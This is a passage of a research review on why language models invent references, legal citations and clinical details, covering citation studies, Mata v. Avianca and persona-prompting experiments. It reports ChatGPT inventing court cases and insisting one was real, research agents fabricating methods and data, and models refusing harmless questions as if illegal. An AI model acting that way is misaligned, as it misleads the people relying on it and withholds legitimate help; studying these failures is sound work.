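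In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in computer science. They asked 13 models for references in 40 research areas and got 331,809 they could check. About half were untraceable, with rates ranging from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The untraceable share rose with the publication year the model gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025.

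That rise partly reflects the limits of the models' training data, since some had probably seen few or no papers from 2025. Models also invent the year when they invent a reference, so if they tend to choose recent dates, recent years will look worse for that reason too.

When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, GPT-5 often cited the same real papers again but usually made up new false ones. They scored stability as 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total references. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones, which means that 100 real references contained about 49 different titles, while 100 invented ones contained about 96.

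The prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty list, explanations and apologies, so the models had no acceptable way to fall short of that number. These rates could therefore be lower when a model is allowed to give fewer references.

Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning didn't help on average, and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But Xu and colleagues turned these features on through a third-party service, so the result may not apply to the search tools in the companies' own products.

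### Longer lists and more blanks

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles. They checked each part of the resulting 108,000 references separately. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, which gave the most references that were fully correct.

| References requested | Correct title | Correct authors | Fully correct reference |
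|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.8% | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 43.4% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 15 | 40.2% | 13.1% | 8.0% |

Asking for more details about each paper matters more here than asking for more papers. Qwen got 40% of titles right in the longest lists, but only 8% of references were correct in every part. Models made the most mistakes with authors' names. In lists of 15, no model got the authors right more than 13.3% of the time. Many of these are errors about real papers, but each extra detail requested gives a model another chance to write something false.

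Longer lists were less accurate for almost every model and reference detail. The first two references in a list were the most accurate. Accuracy fell sharply after them and leveled off from the third onward. Models seem to start with the papers they learned best and then keep adding references.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of list length, but their shortest list had 10 entries. The first two references, which are the best answers, fall from 40% to 13% of the list when it grows from 5 to 15 entries, but only from 20% to 7% when it grows from 10 to 30. The two studies also tested different models, so the difference in list lengths may not fully explain the disagreement.

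Citation style made almost no difference. The error rate for each detail varied by less than 4 percentage points across the eight styles. This isn't evidence that formality has no effect, because all eight styles are academic and the task hardly changed between them. The models had to put their answers into the same five labeled fields whichever style the prompt named.

### Neurons that predict errors

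Chen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B, whether a title, author list or other detail was wrong. Given one wrong and one right entry of the same kind, the classifiers would identify the wrong one 81% to 92% of the time. A classifier trained on one kind of detail was close to useless on the others. The activity therefore carries information about which details the model is getting wrong, but the requested format had no place to express doubt.

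For each kind of detail, they also identified between 30 and 224 neurons, out of nearly 1.8 million, whose activity predicted errors. (A neuron here is a small computing unit in the network.) Making the neurons that predicted title errors four times as active cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. But it also cut the share of correct author lists to zero, so the change may have disrupted the model generally.

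Switching neurons off is a better test, because damaging a model is unlikely to make it more accurate. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. But each test covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. Switching off the neurons for years or venues made those details slightly less accurate. The results are promising, but they come from one model and don't yet show that a few neurons cause invented references.

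### Reports that imitate research

A rigorous report may need methods, data and interviews as well as references. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports by AI research agents into 14 types. The most common, at 18.95% of failures, was strategic content fabrication, which the paper defines as making up believable but baseless "academic or empirical constructs", such as a method, dataset or case study, to make the report look more rigorous and credible than it is.

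One of their examples is an essay Kimi K2 wrote about three investors, for a task that called for "authoritative empirical data support". According to the essay, Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues think the model probably invented this figure, because detailed results for a private investor generally aren't public. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the figure has no source.

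Experts wrote the tasks by adding requirements to short questions from an earlier test. A one-sentence question about why people accept misinformation became a request for a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. An agent can use those sections to describe its literature search, but they could also lead it to describe a study that nobody carried out.

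Comparing the short and expanded tasks is close to an experiment on the effect of demanding specifics. On the expanded tasks, most systems were worse at citing pages that supported their claims. Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the stricter requirements, but the experts also changed the tasks' length, format and scope. An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily an invented one.

The 18.95% figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that about a fifth of reports contained fabrications. It is also less certain than it looks. Five language models proposed the initial failure categories, and human experts refined them using samples of up to 54 reports. A later check found good agreement between experts and a model on three broad groups of failures, but didn't test whether they agreed on which failures were fabrications.

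A model can also mistake a true detail for an invention. Zhang and colleagues print an example of the analyses that guided the coding, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro labels Obsidian Bases, a feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's fabrication. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announced the feature on August 18, 2025, so it probably wasn't in Gemini's training data. Judges with this weakness will overcount fabrications in reports on recent events, where real fabrications are also likely to be common.

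The word "strategic" goes beyond the evidence. The reports show that agents imitated research, but a model could do that by continuing in the style of a research paper, without trying to fool the reader. Better evidence of a strategy would be private reasoning in which a model decided to invent data, or fabrications that became rarer when the model expected someone to check. Zhang and colleagues don't report either.

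### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references end up in journals. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed ID numbers into formatted references. Copilot produced more than ten references, most of which don't appear in public databases. The ID numbers already identified the papers, but Copilot filled in the titles and other details without getting them from the right records.

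In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common invented references are in papers generally, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. (This is a different group from the one that tested frightened remarks in prompts.) They searched for each title in several databases and calculated how much the share of titles they couldn't match had risen since before language models were widely used. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

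| Collection | Main fields | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | computer science, mathematics, physics | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% | 478 |

The social sciences and computer science had the highest rates of any field. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections together would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones.

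These rates are far below those in the laboratory tests because people still choose many references themselves and remove some of the false ones. The rates also can't show whether a formal setting makes models invent more, since nearly all scientific papers are formal and there are no casual ones to compare them with. Differences between fields may mostly reflect how much researchers use AI and how carefully they check its output.

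Rates of invented references were lowest in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and highest in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between. Peer review doesn't seem to catch many invented references. When Zhao and colleagues tracked bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

The invented references tended to name famous researchers. When the named authors matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than the authors named in comparable real references. Famous names make an invented reference look more impressive, but a model could produce them just because they appear often in its training data.

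Other counts show a rise. Topaz's team found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In the Netherlands, the share of articles with such references has grown sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026). An analysis of three computer-science conferences, described in Nature (2026), found that the share of papers with a suspect reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

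The size of the problem is much less certain than its direction. Topaz's team found 56.9 invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central works out to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times as many, despite being for an earlier date. The librarian Aaron Tay notes that Topaz's team tried to verify references with PubMed IDs. An invented reference may not have one, which could explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues may also be counting some real but obscure works as invented.

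Topaz's team also found more invented references in review articles (16.7 per 10,000 papers) than in other articles (10.6). Topaz told 林 that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers often use AI to summarize the literature when writing them. If reviews cite 57% more works, their longer lists alone would explain the difference.

Some untraceable references don't come from AI. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences and found a 2022 computer-security paper that cites a nonexistent conference paper. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

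### Which checks work

The most direct way to check a reference is to look it up in several databases, but a failed search doesn't prove the reference was invented. In their first round of searches, Zhao and colleagues couldn't match 4.9% of references. Many of these were websites, other nonacademic sources, or titles that their software had misread, and further searches and cleaning removed most of the unmatched references. Xu and colleagues had 16 assistants spend about a month checking 2,530 suspicious references by hand, and only 739 proved invalid.

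Comparing details other than the title also helps, since a model can attach the wrong authors or year to a real title. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds candidate papers and then has a language model compare each one with the reference.

A second method is to ask several models the same question and keep the references they agree on. In Naser's study, 16.5% of titles given by a single model matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% given by three or more. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because Naser doesn't say whether they exclude papers that models picked from supplied lists. Models choosing from the same list of real papers would often agree.

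Asking one model the same question several times also works fairly well. Naser found that 88.9% of references that appeared in at least two of three runs were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one. The doubt about the supplied lists applies here too. But Xu and colleagues supplied no lists and also found that real references reappeared much more often than invented ones, which makes this check more credible. The check can wrongly reject real papers that few people cite, because they may appear only once.

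Simply asking a model whether a reference is real is much less reliable. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models, all with web search through the same third-party service, 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. The models averaged 38% correct, worse than guessing. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, got 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

Invented references may also make database checks less reliable over time. Google Scholar can give a nonexistent work its own entry once enough papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it could miss an invented reference that many papers repeat. Even a perfect database would show only that a paper exists, so someone would still have to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

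## What do the legal and medical cases show?

Courts have documented invented citations unusually well because the opposing side has a reason to look them up. The best-known case began with a few short, casual prompts.

### A lawsuit over a serving cart

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

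The court's ruling quotes the prompts. In the first, Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and the reply contained general statements about the law but no cases. He then entered prompts including "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated decisions that no court had issued. It gave one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a volume and page number like those of a real decision, and said the case was real when Schwartz asked.

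Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it in March 2023 without checking the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find several of them, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz handed in text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish".

In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his central point, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel objected more to the lawyers standing by the cases after others had questioned them than to their use of ChatGPT.

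A federal lawsuit is a serious setting, but the prompts quoted in the ruling gave ChatGPT little sign of it. They are informal, one has a typo, and none mentions that the answer was for a court filing. They do concern the law and ask for specifics. ChatGPT began making things up when Schwartz asked for cases, which suggests that the request for specifics mattered more than the legal subject, although a single conversation can't establish that.

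### More than 2,000 cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with a little over 200, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

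Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the count would also fall if lawyers checked more citations before filing, or if judges stopped writing about the invented ones they found. AI use among lawyers seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the people who write court filings followed the same trend, the rate of invention in AI-assisted filings fell faster than the count.

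Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the database can't give a rate. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

A British collection shows how hard it is to learn from such records whether a court's prestige affects how much models invent. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally sorts 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed entries by court. Employment Tribunals account for 24% of them, the High Court for 17% and the Court of Appeal for 1%. These courts hear different numbers of cases from different kinds of people, so the percentages don't show whether models invent less for higher courts. In 64% of the entries, the material came from someone without a lawyer, a category in which Lee includes lawyers representing themselves. Such people may use AI more, check it less, or appear more often in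 tribunals. Lee warns that the figures don't establish how error rates compare between groups.

### Do models do worse on more important courts?

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, avoided this problem by choosing the cases themselves. They drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the US federal courts: the district courts (the lowest level), the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They then asked each of four models, without web search, more than 200,000 questions about these decisions. On questions with a checkable answer, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Both models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the differences between courts are still relevant to the effect of prestige.

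Any answer that didn't match the record counted as a hallucination, including a denial that a real case existed, but a refusal didn't. The table gives GPT-4's rates on the six tasks that all three levels shared, when the prompt began with a few sample questions and answers.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18.1% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
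| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| What is its citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85.4% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| What is a case it cites? | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

Dahl and colleagues report that, across all tasks and models, the hallucination rate was lowest for Supreme Court cases and highest for district court cases. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a court's prestige made models invent more.

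However, the question of which court decided a case exaggerates the difference between courts. Its prompt included the case's citation, which names the series of law reports and so reveals the level of the court. That left one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district court case. A simple average of the six tasks over all four models is 64% for the Supreme Court, 77% for the courts of appeals and 80% for the district courts. Without that question, the averages are 76%, 80% and 79%, and GPT-4's averages fall from 67% for the Supreme Court to 63% for the courts of appeals and 58% for the district courts.

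GPT-4 probably declined to answer more often when a case was obscure, which lowers the hallucination rate, and was probably no better at recalling the district court cases. The results for quotations make this almost certain. When the prompt contained no sample answers, the hallucination rate for quotations from both levels of lower courts was 0.0% for GPT-3.5 and 0.1% for GPT-4. Neither model could have quoted thousands of obscure opinions correctly, so both must have declined nearly every time. For the Supreme Court, where they evidently answered more often, the rates were 23% and 31%.

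With sample answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5's hallucination rate for quotations rose to 100% at all three court levels. Dahl and colleagues found no substantial difference in general between prompts with and without samples, but on this task the samples seem to have replaced refusals with inventions. The stakes, subject and court were the same, and the prompts differed only in whether they included examples of completed answers.

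Without sample answers, the models also tried to quote the Supreme Court more often than other courts, and therefore made up more quotations from it. This hints at a prestige effect, but the models may also have attempted these quotations because Supreme Court cases are more familiar and their names had appeared many times in training.

Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for harder tasks, such as summarizing what a case decided. They asked each question twice, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and counted a hallucination when the two answers contradicted each other. This gives a minimum hallucination rate, because a model can repeat the same falsehood. GPT-4's answers about the central holding contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district court cases. Each figure rests on only 100 cases, but the rate was clearly lower for the Supreme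 Court. It was also slightly lower for district courts than for the more prestigious courts of appeals.

### Famous cases within one court

Comparing cases from the same court gives better evidence because it holds the court's standing fixed. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions. Models hallucinated less about the more prominent cases, and for three of the four models the rate fell much faster above about the 90th percentile of prominence. As with famous scholarly papers, models have probably seen the details of those cases many times in pretraining.

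Comparing the courts of appeals is another way to separate the effect of a court's prestige from that of a model's familiarity with its cases. The models did worst on cases from the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential of these courts. They did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and hears more cases than any other federal appeals court. Among Supreme Court decisions, the models hallucinated least about those from 1953 to 1969 and most about the oldest and newest. None of these results fits a simple effect of prestige in either direction, but most fit the explanation that models hallucinate less about cases that people write about more often.

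The models' guesses leaned toward certain well-known names. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, far too often. Models also name famous researchers in invented scholarly references. Fame may influence which name a model gives, even when it doesn't lead the model to make up more.

### Legal tools that search

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent these errors by having the model look up real documents before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without search, but too often to justify advertising that promised hallucination-free citations.

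Their definition was broad, covering any answer that was wrong or that cited a source that didn't support it. A tool with a database of real cases seldom has to make one up, but it can still cite a real case for a rule that the case doesn't contain. That is still a serious mistake in court, though Castel's objection that the opinion doesn't exist would no longer apply.

AI agents that carry out a legal task in several steps seem to do much worse. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), the best entry, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, hallucinated at least once in 89.0% of its runs. That figure is per run, so the system may still have gotten most of its individual claims right.

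### Four professional subjects

*HalluHard* counts individual claims in three of its four subjects, which makes those three easier to compare. It has 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used, and the others are modeled on past California bar exams. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources.

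The judge, a language model with web search, reads the cited source where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For programming, it checks whole responses for packages, functions and options that don't exist. The table shows the hallucination rates of two leading models from late 2025. Newer models have since overtaken them.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
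|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The 85.6% for medicine counts correct statements as failures if they name a guideline that doesn't contain them, so it doesn't mean that most of Opus's medical statements were false. *HalluHard* reports the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims had a bad reference, such as a source that doesn't exist, and 83.9% had content that the source didn't support. With search, bad references fell to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still had unsupported content.

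All four subjects are professional ones, so the averages can't show whether a serious subject raises the rate. Without search, every model tested had a lower rate in law than in medicine or research, even though law has the most famous inventions. Much of that difference may come from the questions. One legal question is whether a witness may repeat what a mechanic said before an alleged assault, a standard exam problem that textbooks cover at length. The medical questions come from particular guideline documents, and half of the research questions come from papers with 30 citations or fewer.

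A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to comparing a professional subject with a less professional one, using short questions about research papers and artworks. Some items were real but little known, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were made up for the test. The questions were worded the same way for both. The subject seemed to make little difference, but models often gave false answers about the real items and usually declined to answer about the invented ones.

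*HalluHard* suggests that a model has seen a few traces of an obscure item, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but none of an invented one. This matters for law and medicine because many of the items people ask about, such as routine district court decisions and minor guidelines, are obscure. Models also declined to answer the short questions far more often than they did in the main test, which called for long answers. Again, the format of the request seems to affect whether a model admits that it doesn't know.

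In law, medicine and research, the hallucination rate also rose over the three turns of the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first answer came back in later ones. A model does sometimes repeat its own inventions as fact, as it might with the made-up supervisor in the imaginary memo. In programming, where the follow-up questions became narrower, the rate fell.

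More thinking time produced more references but did not always make them more reliable. When Opus answered the legal questions at low effort, the claims the judge checked cited 734 different references. At high effort they cited 1,073, and the hallucination rate was about 45% at both effort levels. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort.

### Invented details in patient cases

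In the best-known medical experiment, Omar, Sorin and colleagues, who later compared hospital notes with Reddit posts, wrote 300 short patient descriptions (*Communications Medicine*, 2025). Each contained one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. If a model elaborated on that detail as though it were real, the researchers counted it as a hallucination.

The six models did this roughly 50% to 80% of the time. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%. A prompt designed to prevent hallucinations lowered GPT-4o's rate to 23% and the average across all six models from 66% to 44%. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect.

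This is mainly adoption. A model that explains what an imaginary blood test measures also makes up the explanation, but the experiment doesn't count these fabrications separately.

These models accepted invented items much more often than the ones in *HalluHard*, which usually declined to answer about made-up artworks and papers. The models here were mostly weaker, but the requests also differed. *HalluHard* asked about the invented item itself, whereas a patient description mentions the item as if it were real, as the requests for nonexistent software packages did, and puts it alongside real symptoms.

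Omar and colleagues also wrote each description in a short and a long version with the same medical content. The short versions produced slightly more hallucinations, the opposite of what we would expect if a fuller clinical account made a model more likely to accept what the prompt says. The difference is small, and both versions read like clinical cases, so this is only weak evidence about formality. Prompt length also differs from answer length, because a longer answer requires the model to supply more details.

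Most of the models elaborated on most of the false details despite the hospital setting, but they did so a third less often when the prompt explicitly warned them. So at least some of the time, they could recognize that something was wrong but didn't act on it without the warning. The hospital setting might still have made them a little more careful. To find out, researchers would need to put the same imaginary blood test in a casual message from a friend.

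### Why courts see so many inventions

Legal and medical questions are hard for reasons unrelated to how serious they sound. The answer must be exact, and it often depends on a decision or guideline that few people have written about. Someone answering casually can truthfully say that "courts have sometimes paused the deadline" without naming a case, but someone writing a brief has to give the case's name, court, year, volume and page.

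Invented legal citations are also much more likely to be noticed because people check them more often. Suppose a model produces 10,000 citations in briefs and 10,000 specific claims in casual chats, and invents 5% of each, or 500. If opposing lawyers and judges check half of the citations, they find about 250 inventions. If friends check one casual claim in a thousand, they find about one at most. The public record would then contain hundreds of legal inventions for every casual one, even though the model invented both at the same rate.

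Punishment also makes legal errors more visible, because a judge who fines a lawyer publishes the reasons. A wrong date in a birthday speech leaves no such record. Errors in a patient's chart fall somewhere in between, since people rely on the chart but no opponent has a motive to search it for mistakes. The long list of legal cases therefore doesn't show that models make up more in law than in medicine, and the *HalluHard* results without search suggest the reverse.

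The record can also understate how often models invent things, because careful lawyers and researchers remove false citations before they file or publish. The databases are therefore good evidence that models can produce convincing inventions and that people miss them, but poor evidence of why models produce them.

Researchers could use the decisions that Dahl and colleagues collected to test the effect of setting directly. They could ask a model for the same case's citation in a message about a quiz night and in a draft brief, with the same blank to fill and the same permission to leave it empty. They could repeat this for famous and obscure cases from each court and count correct answers, inventions and refusals separately. If familiarity is the main cause, the model should invent more citations for obscure cases than for famous ones in both versions. If a serious setting has its own effect,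 the model should invent more citations in the brief than in the quiz message for the same cases.

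## Does playing an expert make a model invent more?

People who use models for professional work often start by giving the model a role, such as "You are a senior lawyer with 20 years of experience." This doesn't teach the model any new case law. But senior lawyers name the case, the court and the page, and a model that imitates them may supply those details even if it hasn't learned them. For the imaginary memo to the appointments committee, the administrator could tell the model that it is an experienced registrar. The model would then write like one, but without the candidate's file that a real registrar would have.

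Playing an expert could also make a model more careful. Good lawyers check their citations, and doctors say what they can't tell without an examination, so a model that imitates them might hedge more or leave some blanks empty.

Researchers call the character that a model takes on, by instruction ("You are a cardiologist") or by default, its persona. Some also use the word for a role that users claim for themselves ("I am a cardiologist"). The difference matters here because only the first kind of persona changes who is supposed to be answering.

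### Giving the model a role

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave six fairly small models personas including writer, mathematician, software engineer and humanities scholar. Each persona came in three lengths, from a single line such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 100 words.

Expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In the main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

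Some of the drop in scores may have little to do with expertise. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3% with matching personas. In the social sciences it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, close to the 25% or so that a model would get by always choosing the same letter on these four-option questions. For the social sciences, Hu and colleagues used a persona described as a capable and helpful assistant, not an expert. It seems unlikely that this removed Llama's knowledge of the subject, so the extra text probably disrupted how the model chose between letters. Joshi and colleagues suspected something similar when an irrelevant sentence lowered scores in their study of praise and threats.

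The MMLU result also can't show whether the models invented more. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so the models never wrote answers in which they could have made something up.

They tested written answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks in eight categories, and had another model score each answer from 1 to 10. Expert personas raised the scores in five categories, including writing, science and extracting information from a text. With the writing persona, the model turned a plain request for feedback on a financial report into an email with a subject line and three numbered points for the supervisor to comment on, and its score rose from 7 to 9. But scores for coding fell, and in one example a model with a mathematician persona got an easy question about dice wrong that it had answered correctly without the persona.

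These results are less consistent than the paper's title implies. With matching personas, Mistral 7B's average score fell in all eight categories, including writing. Each category had only ten tasks, so one or two poor answers could noticeably change an average. The longer versions of the extraction persona also tell the model never to fabricate information that isn't in the text, so a user might get the same gain in extraction by adding that sentence without the job title.

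In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. These questions were closer to ordinary requests for advice. The researchers asked each one with no role, with a general role such as "You are an expert economist", and with a more detailed role from a list of 38. They picked the detailed role in two ways, by taking the closest match in text similarity and by having a second model choose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

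| Role given to the model | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 |
| Detailed role, picked by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 |
| Detailed role, picked by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 |

The roles made answers seem more expert but less clear, and hardly changed their accuracy. Averaged over all the scores, the role picked by a model did slightly better than no role on requests for advice, and on questions about medicine and psychology. Having no role was better for explanations, and for questions about law, finance, science and technology. The differences were small. On requests for advice, for example, the role raised the average from 4.38 to 4.40.

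Models also gave substantially longer answers when assigned a detailed role, which leaves more room for false details. But Xiao and colleagues found that much of the extra text was caveats, technical terms, recommendations and context. Caveats don't add invented facts, and they may explain why the detailed roles scored higher on safety. An exact dose or the name of a guideline, however, could be invented.

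We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the judge's scores, because the judge marked each answer for accuracy without counting the false names and numbers. An invented guideline might even raise the mark for depth if the judge didn't detect that it was false. To learn whether a lawyer role leads to more invented cases, researchers would have to look up every case the model names, with and without the role, and record how many it names and how often it declines. They would also need an unrelated role as a control, because Hu and colleagues found that personas with no connection to the subject lowered MMLU scores too.

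### When the user claims a role

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the user's role rather than the model's. They tested three versions of Claude, two of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from five sets. Before each question, they put a short description of the person asking, which didn't change the correct answer. Some descriptions fit the question, such as a trainee in the study of biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of the field. They picked others at random from a large collection, so the same question might come from an aspiring shipbroker.

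The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, while SimpleQA and TriviaQA contain factual questions with no answer options.

| Model and question set | No role | Matching role | Unrelated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
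| DeepSeek-R1, PubMedQA | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, SimpleQA | 22.2% | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TriviaQA | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

Accuracy often fell, sometimes by a lot, when the user had no apparent reason to ask the question. A matching role sometimes raised accuracy a little. The models were instructed to answer objectively in these tests. In a preliminary test without that instruction, unrelated roles usually changed the Claude models' accuracy more.

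Many of the lost answers were refusals, which count as wrong in this test. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a model was right either with no role or with an unrelated one, but not with both. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know an answer it had given correctly with no role. In 206, it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. When a user who claimed to be a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with illegal activities. In 35 cases, the model took the user's role as its own. After an orthodontist asked about a river, one model replied that "as an orthodontist" its knowledge was limited to dentistry.

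An unrelated role can therefore lower accuracy without making the model invent anything, and it may even prevent some inventions. For example, the model might wrongly say it doesn't know the answer to a question about a river instead of making up a name.

The researchers also varied the user's authority, which could show whether models bluff more for prestigious users. The user asking where the scientist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, for example, was a high school student, a graduate student or a medical historian who had written books on the subject. Claude 3 Sonnet got slightly fewer SimpleQA and TriviaQA questions right for the most senior users, but it did better for them on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the three models in this part of the study, authority made no significant difference on any of the five question sets.

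The descriptions may also have contained clues. The graduate student in the Aschoff example was working on the history of the field "in German universities", which narrows the answer. Rawte and colleagues' comparison of formal and informal wording had the same problem.

Users who sounded skeptical may be more relevant to fabrication than those who sounded senior. One skeptical user was a historian who wanted primary sources before accepting any claim. With skeptical users, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 16.0%. It fell about as much, to 14.5%, with users who would believe anything, so the demand for evidence probably doesn't explain the drop. The models also gave skeptical users more references. Akpinar and colleagues recorded whether an answer cited a source but didn't check whether the source existed. Models invent many references when asked for them, so a user's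 role could increase fabrication this way even if the main answer stays the same.

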